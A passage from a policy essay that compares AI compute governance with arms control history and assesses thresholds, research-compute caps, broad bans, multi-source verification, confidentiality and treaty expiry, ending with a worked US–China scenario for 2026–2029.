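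The limit would cover experiments, data generation, reinforcement learning (RL) and large training runs, so a company could not escape it by moving effort from pretraining to RL. It should also slow the discovery of new algorithms, which limits on perplexity do not restrict. But it would create a different kind of reserve, because a company that abandoned the limit could immediately switch its chips back to research.

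Someone has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, admit that no definition can track exactly which work ends up improving models. They would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI, and they treat anything that needs little compute as negligible. Their definition resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion because it depends on what the work is for, so the same chips running similar code may or may not be covered. Like that criterion, it should still apply when techniques change, but outsiders cannot apply it without seeing a great deal of the company's private work.

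Dean and Larsen consider their basic version too weak to verify a slowdown against companies strongly motivated to evade it. With stricter auditing, they think the error could fall to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company reporting the limit of 20 per cent could actually be at 26 per cent, nearly a third above the limit.

A limit set as a share of total compute also becomes less restrictive as the total grows. Suppose a company with a million chips cuts its research from 660,000 chips to 200,000 to meet a 20 per cent limit. If its total doubles every year, 20 per cent of the total will exceed the original 660,000 after about 21 months. The limit would still keep research compute well below what it would otherwise have been, but no longer below its starting level. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute would avoid this, though better algorithms would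 still make each chip-hour more productive.

Companies have begun to report such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three measures: how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators check them.

### How far the parallel with launchers holds

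Outsiders have a better chance of measuring the size of a training run or a missile silo than of learning what comes out of it. The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of silos while each missile gained warheads, and a compute threshold stays fixed while each operation yields more capability. Experts knew about both problems early. American officials had described a world of missiles with multiple warheads before Nixon signed the agreement, and *Training Compute Thresholds* urged regulators in 2024 to plan to update their thresholds.

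Gerard Smith warned that partial limits would divert the arms race into permitted channels, and his warning applies even more directly to limits based on perplexity. If governments or companies limit only pretraining, Kaplan expects the effort to go into reinforcement learning, as the superpowers put theirs into warheads.

Compute is a worse unit to count than missiles in one respect, because algorithmic efficiency, which determines how much capability a given amount of compute yields, has no known limit. A missile can lift only so much weight, and SALT II allowed at most ten warheads on a land-based missile and fourteen on a submarine-launched one. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year (g = 6), the first tenfold gain takes about 15 months.

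In other respects, compute constrains developers more than silos constrained the superpowers. Engineers could develop MIRVs without building new silos, so the freeze on silos did not slow the technology that undermined it. AI companies, however, need chips to find better algorithms as well as to use them. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A limit on a country's or a company's total compute should therefore slow the algorithmic progress that erodes the limit, which a threshold on single training runs cannot do.

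*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect using METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute and slows when compute growth slows. But the model excludes by assumption the case that worries many safety researchers, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms fast enough for progress to accelerate without more chips.

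Some of the most useful discoveries have also needed very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing FlashAttention, a widely used method for running models faster, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶, and about a fifth of what one chip in the table does in 90 days, so no plausible limit on compute would have prevented FlashAttention's development.

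With any given set of methods, more compute yields a more capable model, and a developer with ten times as many chips as its rivals can usually apply a new method on a larger scale. Limits on compute can therefore keep a small project behind the frontier, but not permanently below a fixed level of danger, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling.

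## What the arms control record implies for the design of AI verification

Better algorithms make any fixed compute limit less effective over time, so the drafters of an AI agreement have to plan how to update it before anyone signs it. Earlier treaties suggest four provisions: a broad ban that extends beyond the list of things inspectors check, a technical body that can change the measures, the use of several different kinds of evidence, and scheduled reviews. Governments have tried all four, with mixed results.

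Draft AI treaties already contain versions of these provisions. One of the most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

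### A broad ban behind the inspected list

The Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion made the Salisbury poison illegal even though the convention's schedules omitted it. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has a similar structure. Its first article forbids developing superintelligence by any means, and later articles set limits that inspectors can measure. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

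Inspectors cannot verify compliance with the broad half of such a rule, because the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test for that. A ban on harmful uses would be no easier to check. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that one model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign on the same day, with "no inspectable change in inventory".

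But a broad ban is useful even if inspectors cannot check it directly, because it gives governments grounds to object to activities that the list omitted. Without it, a government that learned of a dangerous new training method below the threshold would have no more ground for complaint than the Allies had over the gas canisters at Ypres. The draft also links the ban to its numerical limits by presuming that any unauthorised development that exceeds them is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore only have to prove that a run was too large, not what the developer intended.

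The presumption does not help with a run that stays under the limits. Enforcing the ban then depends on a leak or a confession, because a model may leave no trace before someone uses it. Chemists, by contrast, could identify the Novichoks in samples from the victims. A ban would be easier to enforce if it named something outsiders could recognise, such as training intended to reach a given score on an agreed test.

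### Measures that a technical body can change quickly

In 1992 the IAEA's board asked states to report new nuclear plants earlier, without waiting for a new treaty. Drafters of AI agreements want to make such changes routine. Scher and colleagues would let the head of a technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), calls its thresholds "imperfect proxies" and requires members to review them at least once a year.

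The country with the most efficient training methods gains the most from an outdated threshold, so it is most tempted to veto an update when one is most needed. Under New START, Russia's refusal was enough to keep its new kinds of weapon out of the treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia also blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's export control lists. But if the veto is abolished, governments fear being bound by obligations they never accepted. Iran used this argument when it said that the IAEA's 1992 change did not bind it.

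Drafters could avoid much of this conflict by writing the change into the original text. For example, the treaty could lower the threshold by a fixed factor every year unless both governments agreed to stop. Each government would consent to all the reductions when it signed, and neither could later halt them alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a partial version of this rule, because a recommended change to its schedules of chemicals becomes final unless a member objects.

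A schedule can still be wrong, because estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability range from about twofold to sixfold. If the drafters assume a threefold fall and the true rate is sixfold, any safety margin they built into the threshold halves every year. The technical body would therefore need some power to respond to surprises, and a 30-day limit on emergency changes makes that power easier for governments to accept.

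### Evidence of several unlike kinds

The test ban's monitoring network uses four technologies because one may detect a test that another misses, as happened with North Korea's 2009 test. An AI regime could likewise combine chip counts, records of what the chips computed, tests of finished models and interviews with staff.

A regime with three independent sources of evidence, each with a 40 per cent chance of exposing a forbidden training run, would expose about 78 per cent of such runs (1 − 0.6³). If a new training method made one source useless, the other two would still expose 64 per cent. A regime that relied on a single source with a 78 per cent chance would expose none if that source became useless.

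This works only if the sources fail for different reasons. Power meters, network taps and bandwidth limits are most informative about large jobs on many chips, so a method that needs few chips would weaken all three at once. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a wider set of 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research, grouped by target: secret projects, declared high-risk organisations, declared chips, and the general spread of AI technology.

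Scher and colleagues also propose two ways to detect forbidden research that do not depend on the size of a training run. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to track and interview. Approved training runs could also be limited to a list of approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

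Evidence of a violation achieves little if no government acts on it, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), a study of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, proposes that anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse a powerful one. The triggers would need careful tuning, because if 1,000 data centres each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, inspectors would make about ten needless visits a month.

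The most serious objection to adding sources of information is that each one reveals more to inspectors. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose companies' proprietary information. AI data centres are at least as sensitive, because the same cluster may serve customers, train new models and run military software.

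### Better monitoring and the secrets it reveals

Daley argued in August 2026 that better instruments can make agreement harder, even if they let states verify more while intruding less. States can use the software that detects a forbidden training run to infer other things from the same data. Routine compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and a record of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what a rival's future systems could extract from data it hands over today.

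Daley describes a loop. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of espionage. Each improvement in AI-assisted analysis can speed up the loop, because it lets inspectors detect more and also learn more by accident.

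The proposed remedy is "filterability", which means that compliance data can be separated from other secrets, both technically and institutionally. The inspected country must also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For example, hourly power readings from a data centre might show that no large training run took place, but they would also reveal the laboratory's work patterns. A sealed device that both countries had examined could read the meter and report only whether a large run had taken place.

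Even those answers leak information if inspectors can ask enough questions. If they move the threshold each time, ten answers could narrow the size of a run to about a thousandth of its possible range (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Daley therefore wants technical bodies to test what a system reveals when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but whether this would work against a determined state remains conjecture.

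The missile-factory sensor under the INF Treaty and the covered warhead counts under New START are somewhat encouraging precedents because they allowed verification while keeping designs secret. But inspectors used them to check simple physical facts. Whether a training run was legal may depend on its code and data, the things companies most want to protect.

Daley also notes that advance warning of each other's training runs appeals to two countries only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, a condition that no instrument can create. A country that is ahead and expects such a monopoly has little reason to warn its rival.

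### Review and expiry dates

A renewal date forces governments to review an ageing rule and reassures those that fear being locked into it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

Agreements between Washington and Moscow have fared worse. START I expired in December 2009 and New START did not take effect until February 2011, so there were no inspections for 14 months. New START later lapsed with no successor.

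Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year limit, with a possible two-year extension. A new organisation would use the five years to work out when development could safely continue. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond in time if a country outside the agreement started to build one.

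Five years may be too long to go without revising the measures. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. But the follower's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, and after 24 months the follower could catch up in 5.74 months.

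As the time needed to catch up shrinks, deterring cheating requires more monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after month 18.9 of the pause, when catching up takes less than 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it would make the agreement not worthwhile even at the start. These dates depend on assumed gains for each country and on compute doubling every six months. The model also leaves out the harm from exposed secrets, which would make the dates earlier.

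An expiry date also has side effects. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to end will prepare to race as soon as it does, and that lobbyists will know exactly when to apply pressure. Drafters can reduce the damage by having thresholds expire on a fixed date while declarations and inspections continue until a party withdraws. New START's inspections and data exchanges lapsed with its limits, so any new negotiation has to start with less information. However, no clause can make an unwilling government cooperate, and Russia had refused inspections long before the treaty expired.

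### Building before agreement

Governments can start working out how to verify a treaty before they agree on one. In 1976, when there was little political support for a comprehensive nuclear test ban, Sweden proposed that scientists study how to monitor one. The resulting Group of Scientific Experts met under the disarmament conference in Geneva for the next twenty years. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a briefing by the London verification organisation VERTIC, describes the group as mostly seismologists, with a mandate to design a monitoring system but not to negotiate.

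The group organised worldwide trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995, in which countries exchanged and processed seismic data. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the treaty's negotiators drew heavily on the results between 1994 and 1996. This is an insider's account, since Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout, but the group had tested the main elements of the seismic network before the negotiators adopted it. VERTIC also reports a lesson from Ola Dahlman, one of the group's chairmen, that the official link to the conference allowed governments to invest in stations and trials without committing themselves to negotiate.

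The group's work gave negotiators a tested system to adopt when the politics changed, but it did not bring about the treaty by itself. By the end of the 1960s, seismologists had the capability that Washington had wanted in 1963, yet governments did not agree on a ban until 1996.

AI changes too quickly to allow twenty years of preparation. The seismologists could keep refining one system because earthquakes and explosions produced the same kinds of waves in 1995 as in 1976. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, it falls about 2,000-fold in seven years, the time between the seismologists' first two trials. Daley proposes short, revisable cycles of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or parallel national ones. Government agencies, companies and independent scientists would measure what each verification system detects, what confidential information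 it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

Some of the work, such as methods for counting chips or sealing a server, would age more slowly because it depends more on hardware and security engineering than on the latest training technique. Much of this work remains undone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals rely on tools that are not yet good enough for the purpose, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a call for recruits by nacicankaya, describes the research community as in its infancy and short of talent, money and coordination.

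Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors before they covered whole nuclear industries, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete AI system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly when governments become willing. That authority matters because an incomplete system can create false confidence, as the inspections in Iraq did before 1991.

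### Where the analogy fails

Dodge and Hochberg argue that applying the arms control model to AI is a category error, because arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology whose inputs, such as computing time, model weights and talent, cannot be inspected or capped. They also expect American companies to obey a treaty and Beijing to help Chinese companies evade it. They would rather deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

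Their argument is strong against rules on how people use models, but weaker against rules on chips. Export controls also require governments to know where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg describe smuggling and cloud services that get around the controls. If governments can police chips well enough to deny them to a rival, they can probably count many of them too. The worry about one-sided compliance is harder to answer, because journalists, courts and whistleblowers would reveal more about American laboratories than about Chinese ones.

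Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI methods change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical convention's 1997 protocols still largely hold. The Novichoks suggest that this somewhat overstates how well those protocols have lasted. Rapid change weakens any fixed list and any evidence tied to current training methods, and it strengthens the case for a broad ban, quick revision and early review dates.

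Models are also easy to copy. Anyone who has a model's weights can duplicate the file, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. A government that builds one forbidden missile still has to build the next, and inspectors can watch workers cut missiles up. Easy copying weakens a broad ban, which mostly works after a violation is discovered. It also makes a lapse between agreements more dangerous, because a later treaty cannot undo what developers trained in the gap. The case for gathering evidence during training is stronger as a result, since, as Daley points out, a regime that finds a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning.

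Private companies hold most of the technology, which makes it harder to staff a technical body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Companies will also resist intrusive monitoring to protect their trade secrets. But private ownership widens the range of evidence, at least in the United States, where employees can resign and speak publicly and two companies have already let in outside evaluators.

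Unlike nuclear weapons, AI could help inspectors do their work. AI systems could read computing logs, compare satellite images and search training code for unfamiliar methods. This would make it cheaper to combine many kinds of evidence and to notice when a threshold needs changing. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring prolonged cooperation by more than a year. But both governments would have to trust the AI doing the analysis, and the same system could extract secrets. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, a proposal to verify the Biological Weapons Convention with AI is likely to face the same political and technical obstacles as earlier diplomatic efforts.

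### One agreement from 2026 to 2029

Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement in December 2026 to give each other advance notice of large training runs. They want early warning of any model that could design a new nerve agent and a practical way to make it. Training such a model takes 10²⁶ operations at first, and that number falls by a factor of three each year. For a safety margin, they set the notice threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

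In the plain version of the agreement, the threshold changes only if both governments consent, and the only evidence is the companies' own computing records. In the other version, the two governments add four provisions:

- Developers must declare any training meant to produce the dangerous ability, however little compute it uses.
- The threshold falls threefold every December unless both governments agree to stop it, and a technical body can lower it further for 30 days.
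- Inspectors also count chips, interview staff and give every declared model the same tests.
- The governments review the measures in June 2028. The threshold expires in December 2029, but declarations and inspections continue until one side withdraws.

| December | Operations the dangerous model needs | Fixed threshold | Falling threshold | Chips needed to reach the falling threshold in 90 days |
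|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 3,100 |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 340 |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 110 |

Both versions of the agreement work in 2027. In spring 2028, a company gives a model it has already declared further training in chemistry, using 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. The company doesn't have to declare this run under the plain agreement, but it does under the fuller one because of the run's purpose. If it stays silent, it breaks the fuller agreement, and an employee can report the violation.

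In January 2029 the compute needed to train the dangerous model from scratch falls below 10²⁵ operations. Under the plain agreement, a company can then build it legally without declaring it to anyone, while officials may be reading many declarations about ordinary models. Changing the threshold requires the consent of both governments, and the government whose companies have the better methods refuses.

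The falling threshold keeps its tenfold margin if the forecast of threefold progress is right. If progress is sixfold, the margin shrinks to 1.25-fold by December 2029. The common tests would probably reveal the faster progress before then, because declared models would score higher than expected for their compute. The technical body could then lower the threshold for 30 days, but either government could refuse to make the cut permanent.

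By December 2029, however, a developer could reach the falling threshold with about 110 chips. That would make the threshold much harder to verify, because Baker and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands. The fixed threshold would still be easy to verify, but only the falling one would still cover the dangerous model. At the review in June 2028, the two governments would have to decide whether to put every cluster of more than 16 chips under inspection, as Scher and colleagues propose, or to rely on small developers to report themselves.
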